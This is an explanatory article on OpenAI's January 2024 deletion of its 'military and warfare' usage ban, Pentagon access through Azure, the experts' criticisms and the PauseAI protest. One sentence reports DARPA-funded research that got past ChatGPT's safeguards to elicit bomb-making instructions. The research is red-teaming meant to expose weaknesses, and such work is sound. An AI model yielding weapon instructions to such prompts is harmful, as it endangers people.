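# The backlash to OpenAI's removal of its ban on "military and warfare" use, January 2024

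## What the ban said, how far it reached and how it was removed

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the GPT series of language models. Anyone who uses these products through OpenAI agrees to its usage policies, a public list of things that customers may not do with them. Until 10 January 2024 the list included "military and warfare". On that day OpenAI replaced the page with a rewritten version that omitted those words, without announcing the deletion. The news site The Intercept reported it two days later. Critics thought the change opened the way to work with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War), while OpenAI described it as a clarification. Protesters came to the company's offices in February 2024, and over the next two years OpenAI took on military contracts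 of its own.

### What kind of rule it was

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the standard agreement for companies and developers, made the usage policies part of the contract. Customers promised to follow them, and OpenAI could cut off a customer for "repeated or material violations". OpenAI did not promise to keep any particular ban. An unofficial copy of the 15 February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) says that the policies "may change as we learn more" about how people use and abuse the models. The business terms promised thirty days' notice of some updates, but this protected customers, who lose nothing when a ban is removed. Most of the people with a reason to object were not customers, so they had no agreement with OpenAI to invoke.

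OpenAI removed the ban on military work from its terms of use, not from its founding principles. Those principles are in the OpenAI Charter, a separate document from 2018. In it, the company commits to the aim that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, should benefit all of humanity. The charter does not list banned uses for customers, and OpenAI did not change it in January 2024.

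Both sides sign a negotiated contract, which can loosen or tighten the public rules for a single customer and which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar national security and intelligence purposes "without our review and approval" and let OpenAI grant case-by-case exceptions to chosen partners, sometimes under written terms. Those terms are hard to find out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) rests on a heavily redacted contract document that the site obtained only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and OpenAI and the Pentagon then denied that the document was the final version.

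In a letter on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes "policy-level restrictions" on commercial users from "model-level safeguards", which are meant to reduce the risk that a model helps with serious harm. Deleting a line from the usage policies does not by itself change what ChatGPT will refuse to answer, and a soldier's use of ChatGPT can still break the policies even if the model answers the question.

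### The two texts

The February 2023 policy listed banned uses under the heading "Disallowed usage", from illegal activity and malware to political campaigning. One entry was activity with a high risk of physical harm. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, the January 2024 report that broke the story, that entry included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new page replaced the entry with a general instruction that gave weapons as an example.

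| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | no "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" | no counterpart |

The ban's wording is well documented. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of the page before and after the change, and its description of the two versions matches The Intercept's. The Intercept had quoted the military clause from the live page in May 2023, well before the dispute began.

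On weapons the new text is, if anything, a little wider, since it covers using them as well as developing them. But it drops the ban on "military and warfare" use, shown in the last row. That ban had covered a whole field of activity, whereas the new text rules out only certain acts, whoever commits them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the policy banned any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. An army office that uses it to help with procurement orders does none of these things, and neither, on the face of it, does an analyst who uses it to summarise reports. The rewritten page was also more permissive in tone. The Independent's *OpenAI* report quoted the line "you should have the flexibility to use our services as you see fit".

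The more natural reading of the old clause is that it banned all military use, and OpenAI should be held to that reading. People who dealt with the rule at the company took it that way. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called it "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in an interview that appears in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). Sarah Shoker, who led the company's Geopolitics Team for about three years and whose colleagues often asked her for feedback on these policies, recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. The clause's position in the policy leaves some room for doubt. It stood under a heading about physical harm, so a lawyer might argue that it covered only military uses that could hurt somebody,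 and not payroll or software repair. OpenAI later relied on a similar doubt when it said it had been unclear whether the old wording permitted its cybersecurity work.

### The deletion and its discovery

OpenAI published the new page on Wednesday 10 January 2024. In a one-sentence entry in the changelog at the foot of its usage policies, the company wrote that it had updated them "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning military use.

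The Intercept's headline and much of the later coverage said that OpenAI removed the ban "quietly". The word fits the changelog, which recorded a revision but did not mention that the rules on military use had changed. OpenAI did not conceal the rewrite itself, since the page was public and anyone with a copy of the old version could compare the two. Other changelog entries were more specific. In February 2021 OpenAI noted a clarification about tweet generators, and in November 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to register their applications, which also loosened the rules. It could have recorded the end of the military ban in the same way.

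The Information, a technology news site, remarked the following week that hardly anyone had noticed the change until Friday 12 January, when The Intercept published Sam Biddle's report. Felix had told The Intercept by email that OpenAI wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember, because everyday users worldwide now had the tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use.

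OpenAI gave a fuller explanation only after The Intercept published its article. It said that some national security uses fitted its mission and that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It said the update was meant to make it possible to discuss such work. The Intercept added this statement to its article on 16 January, but Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) had carried it since the morning of 14 January. Also on 16 January, Makanju confirmed the DARPA work in an interview with Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans, and presented the deletion as part of a broader update.

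The order of events reflects badly on OpenAI. While the deletion was still unreported, OpenAI explained the change by saying the new policy was "clearer" and "more readable". It gave the national security reason, the only one that explains why this clause in particular had to go, when reporters were already asking about the deletion. The timing does not make that reason false, but OpenAI left the most important part of the explanation out of the changelog.

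OpenAI's own employees may also have lacked information. In February 2026, after leaving the company, Shoker argued that AI firms should be much more forthright about what their military rules permit, both with the public and "frankly, to their own employees". In her view, vagueness is useful to a company's leaders because it preserves "optionality". Her remarks concern several companies over several years, and she says she draws only on public reporting, so they are better evidence of a habit than of what happened inside OpenAI that week in January 2024.

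### How far the ban had reached

The record for 2023 does not support the idea that the ban blocked all military use until OpenAI removed it on 10 January 2024.

In March of that year Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference in Virginia that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things that human analysts might miss. Such use appeared to violate OpenAI's policy, which barred both military use and "high risk government decision-making". The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, referred questions to a spokesperson, Alex Beck. Asked how OpenAI would enforce its policy in such a case, Beck sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. On paper OpenAI could demand changes from an offending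 customer, or suspend or close the account, but it would not say whether it would do so to a Pentagon agency.

Some military use was already going on. The Intercept looked through custom chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were using them to speed up paperwork. Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at DARPA, told a defence industry symposium in October 2023 that he had funded research which got past ChatGPT's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb. Such work aims to expose weaknesses, and few would call it warfare, but a military agency was still paying for experiments on a product whose rules excluded the military. When The Washington Times (2024) asked OpenAI whether DARPA had broken those rules, OpenAI replied with its general statement about clarity.

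In August 2023, five months before the military clause was removed, DARPA (2023) announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would make technology and expertise available to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build automated cybersecurity systems. Usage policies bind customers, so OpenAI was arguably free to do this regardless of what its policy prohibited. Still, the collaboration shows that the clause did not stop the company from working with the Pentagon, and it bears out OpenAI's later claim that the rule did not match its work.

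The largest gap in the ban's reach was Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, sold access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. In April 2023, a customer asked on Microsoft's help forum whether all of OpenAI's usage policies applied to Azure OpenAI (Gulis, 2023, *Do all the OpenAI Usage Policies applicable for Azure OpenAI?*). A Microsoft moderator answered that the service "has its own usage policies and terms of service". Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* likewise refers customers to Microsoft's acceptable use policy. But in its February 2023 text, OpenAI wrote that its policies applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", which, taken literally, would include people who reached the models through Azure. The two companies' documents conflict over whose rules applied on Azure. Microsoft held the contract with the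 customer, and in practice its rules prevailed.

In June 2023 Microsoft opened the service to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for American public bodies, and suggested uses such as summarising field reports and writing code. The Pentagon was among those customers. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg that the centre would experiment with OpenAI's models through the service (*Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies*, 2023). OpenAI removed the military clause seven months later.

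In March 2026 WIRED reported, from unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had tried out Azure OpenAI in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays the report, along with a Microsoft spokesperson's confirmation that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms. The spokesperson did not say when it became available to the Pentagon. Anonymous sourcing normally calls for some caution, but the 2023 confirmation from the Pentagon's own research library supports the report. "Workaround" is a poor choice of word because it suggests secrecy, and Microsoft had advertised the route in a blog post.

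The Pentagon probably made only modest use of the Azure OpenAI Service in 2023, though the extent is harder to establish. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the service's approval for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information, to September 2024. Experiments in 2023 presumably used less sensitive data. Approval for secret and top secret material came in early 2025. The Pentagon had a way to access OpenAI's models before the ban ended, but the clearances that made wider use practical came afterward.

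In October 2023, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation on generative AI at a Pentagon AI training seminar hosted by the US Space Force in Los Angeles. One slide proposed using DALL-E to create images for training "battle management systems", the command software that gives officers an overview of a fight and helps them coordinate artillery, troop movements and airstrike targets. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) is based on the slides, which the journalist Jack Poulson found on a contractor's public website. The slides listed this use among "common" ones, but Microsoft said that it was only a potential use and that it had not begun any such work. OpenAI, which also gave a presentation at the seminar, said that it had no part in Microsoft's and had not sold the Pentagon anything.

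The pitch is evidence of what Microsoft thought it could sell, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a battlefield system on DALL-E's images. It is relevant here because the two companies gave different answers about whose rules would have applied. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, pointed to OpenAI's policies, which still prohibited using its tools to develop or use weapons. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies would govern if the Pentagon used DALL-E through a Microsoft contract.

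## The critics' case and OpenAI's case

The ban had not stopped the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models, but several experts still thought OpenAI was wrong to drop it. Most of the public criticism came from Heidy Khlaaf, Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West, who all spoke to The Intercept. Spokesperson Niko Felix and vice president Anna Makanju responded for OpenAI.

Few others joined in. Stop Killer Robots, the best-known coalition against autonomous weapons, seems to have issued no statement on the change that month. The closest link to such campaigns is Suchman, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The news site Common Dreams printed OpenAI's statement alongside warnings about "killer robots", but these concerned autonomous weapons in general. Independent defenders of the change were just as rare. Sumability's *OpenAI Lifts Ban on Military Uses of AI, Now Allowing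 Defense Applications* (2024), an automated digest of a news report, cites unnamed experts who say the US military will inevitably adopt AI because adversaries such as China are using it. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether OpenAI should supply it.

### Lawful use and safe use

Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, was then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits. She argued that the old text ruled out military work whether or not it was legal, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a legal test permits it. She added that language models output made-up facts, carry biases and are often inaccurate. She concluded that using them in war "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations", with more civilian deaths.

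Her first point is only partly right about the text. In the copy kept by WiredWhite, the new policy has four universal rules. The first requires users to obey the law, and the second prohibits them from harming themselves or others, without limiting this to unlawful harm. Read literally, the new policy is stricter than the law of war, because a soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy still harms someone.

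Khlaaf's distrust of legality as a limit is better supported. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", which the US government calls a flexible term. Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, gives older examples of officials stretching the law, such as the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's exclusion of certain civilians from its count of drone-strike casualties. This matters little if OpenAI reads "harm" strictly, but Khlaaf's objection holds in full if OpenAI reads it as "unlawful harm".

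The "can only" in her second point is too strong, because a model's mistakes matter more in some tasks than in others. But the Pentagon shared some of her caution. According to The Washington Times, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, told reporters in November 2023 that most commercial AI systems were not mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, even though the department had found more than 180 cases where generative AI could help. OpenAI replied later, in its undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, arguing that AI may help people who make decisions about force to act more precisely and with fewer errors. Comparing a model's errors with those of human staff doing the same work would help to decide between these claims, but neither side offered such a comparison in January 2024.

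Khlaaf also cited a paper she had written while working at OpenAI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) examined Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. In hazard analysis, a routine method in safety engineering, analysts list what could go wrong, then grade each hazard by severity (from 1, catastrophic, to 4, minor) and likelihood (from A, frequent, to E, improbable). The team based its likelihood scale on a Pentagon safety standard.

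In one hazard on their list, someone gives Codex a description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes some of the software for it. The team feared this would make it easier for "malicious state actors or political groups" to build systems that kill civilians and soldiers. They rated the hazard 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. On their scale, a 1E hazard is acceptable once management has reviewed it. They suggested limiting how much code a user could request, and warned that the risk might grow as the model improved.

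As Khlaaf said, people at OpenAI had thought about weapons well before 2024. But the paper does not consider a lawful army as a customer, and The Intercept's summary, that it "specifically flagged the risk of military use", is broader than what the team wrote. Two other passages support her argument better. The team graded biased code 2B, which is "unacceptable" on their scale until someone adds safeguards. They also worried that people would trust the model's output too much and miss important details, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". Both hazards arise when a well-meaning user relies on a flawed answer, which is the danger she saw in military operations.

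### Weapons and the systems around them

Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, objected to treating weapons as separate from command and control, the arrangements for passing information up and orders down through which armed forces use them. A rule against developing or using weapons doesn't cover most of these arrangements, so OpenAI could support what she called "operational infrastructures" and stay within its policy. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while denying any part in weapons.

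Felix answered part of this criticism by saying that the new policy also forbids injuring people, and that this applies to the military. Software that directs a strike helps to injure people, but Felix did not say whether OpenAI would count that help as a breach.

One difficulty with Suchman's argument is that it has no obvious stopping point. If command software is part of the weapon, then perhaps so is the software that orders spare parts or pays the crew. The Intercept came close to this view, arguing that even non-violent uses would aid "an institution whose main purpose is lethality". Someone who wants OpenAI to stay out of military work altogether can accept that and ask for the old clause back. But Suchman's remarks don't draw a line between repairing the Pentagon's software and helping to choose targets, which anyone who accepts only the first would need.

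OpenAI later accepted much of her premise but drew the opposite conclusion. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI declines to separate offensive from defensive uses and says that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed". Its reviewers are to consider a system's role in targeting, how close it comes to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively.

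Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, questioned the timing. She called it "a notable moment" to delete the words, given the use of AI in "the targeting of civilians in Gaza". Her criticism was of OpenAI's judgement in relaxing its rule during a war in which AI helped to pick targets, and she did not claim that its models had any part in the targeting. OpenAI did not address this criticism in Felix's emails or in its fuller statement.

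She also thought the new language left enforcement vague. The old rule had the same problem, since OpenAI had refused in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban. But the rewrite made breaches harder for outsiders to identify. Before the change, a journalist who learned that an army office was using ChatGPT could point to an apparent breach. Now the journalist also has to find out what the office was using it for, which armies seldom publish.

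### OpenAI's reasons

Felix defended the new wording by saying that a principle like "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped", and that the policy gave weapons and injury as clear examples. This defense is reasonable for somebody building a chatbot at home but less convincing for an army. "No military use" needs hardly any interpretation, while an officer who reads "don't harm others" has to work out whether preparing a briefing counts as harm.

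At least one outside reader saw the rewrite as a cleanup of the wording. Bai (2024) described the universal rules as the existing restrictions rephrased with added examples, in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a note for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The note does not mention the military clause.

Makanju made the more substantial argument at Davos, saying in effect that some work with the military is plainly good and that "many people thought" the old near-blanket ban forbade it. She had two projects in mind.

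The AI Cyber Challenge, the larger of the two, was a two-year contest in which DARPA (2023) asked entrants to build systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. It focused on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. According to the Linux Foundation, such code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, from phones to electrical grids. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offered entrants credits for their models and computing resources, and DARPA announced that the companies would also design test problems.

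The contest ended in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Teams submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, and DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source so that civilian programmers could use them too.

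Few Pentagon projects are more benign than the AI Cyber Challenge, and Khlaaf's own employer, Trail of Bits, was keen to take part. The firm's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2023) announced its entry a month before the dispute and mentioned security tools it had already built for DARPA and the US Navy. Trail of Bits finished second and won $3 million. Its entry was consistent with Khlaaf's position, which opposed unreliable models in warfare and not every contract with a military agency. But most of OpenAI's critics had little reason to oppose the project, even though it was the company's best example.

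The other project was much less developed. Makanju said OpenAI had "been exploring" whether its technology could help prevent suicide among veterans, and Stars and Stripes noted that she gave no further details. The project is also a weak example of what the military clause prevented, because veterans have left the armed forces. OpenAI's 2023 policies also separately banned telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, which could have hindered a suicide-prevention tool whoever commissioned it.

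Even if both projects were good, OpenAI could have pursued them without deleting the clause. It could have kept the ban and added an exception for cyber defence, or for non-combat work that it had approved. Its 2026 policies take roughly that form, with a general bar on national security uses that OpenAI has not reviewed, so such a rule was feasible. OpenAI had been helping DARPA since August 2023 under a policy that seemed to forbid military work. It was right to clear that up, but the replacement policy contained no rule about armed forces.

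OpenAI made a more ambitious argument only briefly in January 2024, when Makanju said at Davos that democracies "need to be in the lead" on AI, as Stars and Stripes reported. The company has since developed this at length, arguing that democratic governments need powerful AI to defend themselves, and that governments that answer to voters, not "a small group of private actors", should make decisions about force. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI adds that the people who defend the country should have "the best tools available".

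The argument that elected governments should decide how to use force is the strongest reply to Khlaaf and Suchman, because it challenges a company's right to decide such things at all. A critic can answer that a company's refusal to sell is not a veto, since a government can buy from another company or build its own models. By the same argument, it is also not clear why OpenAI should forbid elected governments to use its models for weapons, yet it kept that rule in 2024 and cited it in its own defence.

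### Three uses under the two texts

The strength of each side's case depends largely on whether the old clause covered all military use, which is the more natural reading, or only military use that risked physical harm.

| Job for a military customer | Old text | New text | What the new text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in open-source software | bars it on the broad reading, probably permits it on the narrow one | permits it | using a flaw to attack instead of repairing it |
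| Processing procurement orders | bars it on the broad reading, probably permits it on the narrow one | permits it | orders for weapons |
| Summarising intelligence for a strike | bars it on either reading | arguably bars it | whether helping to plan a strike counts as harming people |

Nobody in the dispute objected to fixing security flaws, but the same flaws can be used to break into a system. The new text forbids "unauthorized activities" that violate a system's security without specifying whose authorisation counts. A military unit that broke into an enemy's network would have its commander's authorisation but not the network owner's.

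The January 2024 policy banned developing or using weapons but did not mention procuring them. Military procurement covers artillery shells as well as boots and printer paper, and a clerk who orders shells is neither developing a weapon nor, in the ordinary sense, using one. OpenAI has since closed this gap. Its current usage policies ban weapons "development, procurement, or use". The earlier omission lends a little support to Suchman's point about how much a narrow weapons rule can miss.

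In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, an article for The Information, Palazzolo thought the new policy would let the military use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data. That seems right for routine reports. The case is harder when an analyst prepares a summary for a particular attack, because the purpose is to injure people or destroy property. The best ground for forbidding this may be the third of the four rules, which neither side brought up. Under it, users may not "repurpose or distribute output" to harm others. But its examples include fraud, spam and bullying, so its drafters were probably not thinking of military attacks.

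OpenAI's public statement also listed communications surveillance among the banned uses, which might rule out summarizing intercepted calls but not satellite images. Khlaaf's worry about errors is strongest in this example, because a model could invent a detail about who is inside a building and an officer short of time might not check it. The old policy banned this use and the new one left it to OpenAI's interpretation, so the critics were right here that the rewrite weakened the policy.

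### Why the wording stayed vague

Shoker thinks companies keep such wording "vague by design" to preserve their options, and she calls the 2024 language "light on specifics, to put it mildly".

Her example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that the trial would have to comply with the usage policies. Shoker replies that this settles very little, because if a model only turns a commander's spoken order into digital instructions, one reader will conclude that OpenAI is helping to build a weapon and another that the model is separate from the weapon. She also advises readers to be wary when a company describes its military work as not "offensive" or not "kinetic", meaning that it does not involve direct physical force. She recalls that Google called its object-detection software for the Pentagon "non-offensive" in 2018.

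A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI could not have foreseen every military request in 2024, and a detailed list would soon have gone out of date. The company now compares its approach to the common law, in which judges clarify general principles case by case. The comparison would be more reassuring if OpenAI published its decisions, as courts normally do, but it promises to share its precedents "with the company".

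## The protest at OpenAI's offices and the dispute over its message

On Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees left work. They called on the company to give up its military work and stop developing AGI, and they pleaded with its engineers to quit working on advanced AI.

VentureBeat interviewed the two organisers, Holly Elmore and Sam Kirchner. Elmore leads PauseAI US, the American branch of a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Kirchner had founded the group No AGI. PauseAI US later said that it did most of the organising, in a statement posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a November 2025 WIRED report.

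The groups disagreed about whether AGI should ever be built. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause" until AGI is safe. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a discussion recorded shortly before the protest, she said she could imagine a research breakthrough that would lead her to stop campaigning, though she thought the problem might have no solution. Kirchner opposed ever building AGI. He feared that machines able to do everything would deprive people of the work that gives their lives meaning, which he called "the psychological threat". He preferred whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in a computer. Both could ask OpenAI to stop now because they differed only over what should happen later. The alliance was short-lived. Elmore told Fortune (2026) that she had "kicked them out", meaning Kirchner and an associate, and PauseAI US says the quarrel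 was over illegal direct action.

### How the Pentagon became the topic

Elmore said she planned the protest about six weeks ahead, before OpenAI deleted the military clause, and meant it as a general protest against the company. Her first protest, at Meta's San Francisco office, had drawn 25 people and more press attention than she could easily handle. A later one, about a British government summit on AI safety, drew less attention. She suspected that onlookers find a dispute with a specific company easier to follow than an appeal to governments.

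The news about the Pentagon gave Elmore a new objection to OpenAI. PauseAI's organisers distinguish a "small ask", a specific and topical demand that gives reporters a reason to write, from the "big ask", which is always a pause. In the recorded discussion, Elmore had already decided to lead the press release with the military client, but she had no specific demand to go with it. Small asks felt "very performative" to her because the company was not going to grant them. A participant named Max suggested asking OpenAI to roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, and she welcomed the idea.

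PauseAI began its event page, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, with the general case for a pause. It said that more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter calling for one, and that Altman had said developers should hit the brakes if models improved in ways they did not fully understand. Under the next heading, "Stop working with the Pentagon!", PauseAI demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and take no military clients.

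The small ask got the protest into the news. PauseAI's press page lists six articles about the protest, and four of the headlines mention the military or the Pentagon. But The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* presented AGI as the protesters' main concern. Elmore later said that the call for a pause is all that most onlookers learn of PauseAI's message. Judging by the headlines, many readers probably learned about the Pentagon first, so it matters whether the organisers described that part accurately.

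### Promises that a company can revise

According to the announcement, OpenAI cannot be trusted if its "ethical and safety boundaries" can be "revised out of convenience". This argument applies to much more than military contracts, because OpenAI also says that it will develop AGI safely, and outsiders have few ways to hold it to that. If it drops a published limit once the limit becomes inconvenient, it may drop its other limits for the same reason.

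Elmore compared the deletion to what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman but he returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. She told VentureBeat that Altman had been "bragging that the board could fire him" in June of that year, but that November showed it couldn't. She saw "a similar thing" in the usage policies and asked what they were for "if they don't actually restrict OpenAI". She concluded that companies cannot govern themselves and need external regulation.

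The two events are only loosely comparable. The board had formal power over Altman and used it to dismiss him, but had to back down when employees and investors refused to accept the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI had any power over its usage policies, and its terms allowed it to change them. The failed dismissal is much stronger evidence for regulation, because a check on the company's chief executive failed. The deletion supports the more modest complaint that OpenAI would drop a public limit on its customers without pointing this out.

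A company can revise its rules in good faith. If a rule prevents it from repairing open-source software, it should change the rule, and saying it did so "out of convenience" assumes the worst about its reasons. The protesters' argument has force because OpenAI did not mention the deletion in its changelog, which left outsiders with no stated reason to evaluate.

### The charter error

The first publicity for the protest said that OpenAI had changed its charter, its founding statement of principles. The company had changed only its usage policies, which was far less serious. Elmore made the same mistake in The Inside View's recording. She added that employees had voted on the charter several years earlier and, she thought, had affirmed that OpenAI would not work with militaries. The charter contains no such commitment.

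Elmore discovered the error before the protest. She explained that she had quoted the charter early in her drafting and then begun calling the usage policy a charter too, which her proofreaders did not notice. She corrected the press release, added a note about the earlier wording to the event description, and told the protesters' group chat that changing a usage policy was much less bad than changing the charter. The protest would go ahead because she had planned it before the military story arose.

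The corrected announcement still contained two smaller misquotations. It quoted OpenAI's policy as banning activities with "a high chance of causing harm", but the policy had referred to a high risk of *physical* harm. It also quoted the charter as defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at "all economically valuable work", where the charter has "most". The second error helps Kirchner's argument about work and meaning in the next sentence, but neither makes much difference to the case about the Pentagon.

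### Did the corrected announcement still mislead?

Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on the dangers of AI, attended the protest. He accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake but objected to the messaging that remained. The next day he published *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI.

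The corrected text said that OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses and that TIME had then reported that it "would be taking the Pentagon as a client". It did not mention that the known work was open-source cybersecurity and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, or that OpenAI still prohibited using its service for weapons. Samin thought readers would conclude that OpenAI had started helping the Pentagon fight. He spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the work was, and he believed that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they feared it might help Israel. This evidence is one critic's account of a handful of people, but they are the kind of people the announcement was meant to reach.

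Samin sensibly suggested that organisers should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn the details. The announcement fails this test for anyone who objects to weapons but not to fixing software, though it passes for anyone who wants OpenAI to have nothing to do with armed forces, as the small ask demanded.

Another participant in the thread, Jason, put himself in the place of a reader who knew almost nothing about AI safety. He found the passage "significantly misleading", because an ordinary reader would assume traditional military work, and because the word "Then" linked the Pentagon to a sentence about warfare and harm. He thought this was true whether the text said "charter" or "usage policy". He declined to call it deceptive, since that would require judging the writer's intent. He also thought such wording was bad strategy, because a reader who decides that both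 sides are spinning the facts will probably do nothing, which helps the more powerful side.

Jason's reading of the passage is right, and "Then" is more misleading than he noticed. OpenAI's work with DARPA was public months before the deletion, but the word implies that it came afterward.

The missing details were not hard to find. Bloomberg had described both projects on 16 January, a day before the TIME article that the announcement cited. In The Inside View's recording, Max mentioned the cybersecurity work and OpenAI's assurance that it would not build weapons. Elmore had said earlier in that conversation that she did not know what the relationship with the Pentagon involved. When the host questioned protesting on so little information, she asked whether they should wait for certainty when OpenAI "strategically" kept such things from them. OpenAI had already answered reporters, however,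 so her question was less apt here than it often is for a secretive company.

### Elmore's replies

Elmore told Jason that she had perhaps suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what a reader doesn't know. She had not expected people to assume that the work involved combat or weapons, and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to warn her. She also said she should have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy once she realised that only the usage policies had changed. She had been busy with logistics and had rushed out a one-word correction without rethinking the rest. She denied intending to mislead anyone.

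Samin replied that he had warned her on 31 January that people without the context might misunderstand. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing and had taken them mainly as a request for more detail than would fit in publicity material. Their public exchange doesn't establish what she understood at the time, but Jason's objection to the text is valid either way.

Her point about space is weak here, because adding "on cybersecurity" would have taken two words and the announcement had room for a paragraph on AGI and the meaning of work. The Decoder explained the nature of the projects in one short sentence. VentureBeat, which quoted the announcement, wrote only that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon "as a client", so at least one news report repeated the omission.

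She had a stronger case when she denied that the type of work was the main issue. She argued that starting to work with the military at all was worth opposing, and that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for more. Max had similarly argued before the protest that if nobody objected to this step, OpenAI would learn that it could take another. People could reasonably predict this in February 2024 without any evidence of weapons work, but the argument would have been just as strong in a text that said what the first step was. Elmore said that in other communications she had mentioned the remaining weapons ban and asked how anyone could know that it would not be removed next. That version would have answered most of Samin's first objection.

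Samin also overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI was "only" working on cybersecurity with DARPA and holding talks about veterans. On 31 January a senior Pentagon official had announced plans to sign a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenAI within a few months, as Roaten (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Such agreements let a government body and a company share staff, equipment or expertise for research. The plan shows that the relationship was already growing beyond the two projects Samin listed, though it does not show that OpenAI was helping with weapons. Neither his post nor the protest announcement mentions the planned agreement.

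### Whether the old policy had restrained OpenAI

Samin also objected that the old policy had never stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the Pentagon. The policy governed the publicly available service, so the "boundaries" in the announcement limited customers rather than the company. He added that OpenAI had made the changes mostly for readability.

Samin was right on the legal point, and OpenAI was helping DARPA and the Pentagon had access to its models through Azure OpenAI before the ban ended. But OpenAI's account suggests the ban was more of an obstacle than Samin allowed, since the company told The Washington Times that one aim of the update was "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work. Even a rule that no court would enforce can discourage a company's staff from pursuing a contract. OpenAI had also offered more than readability as an explanation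 for the change by the time Samin wrote.

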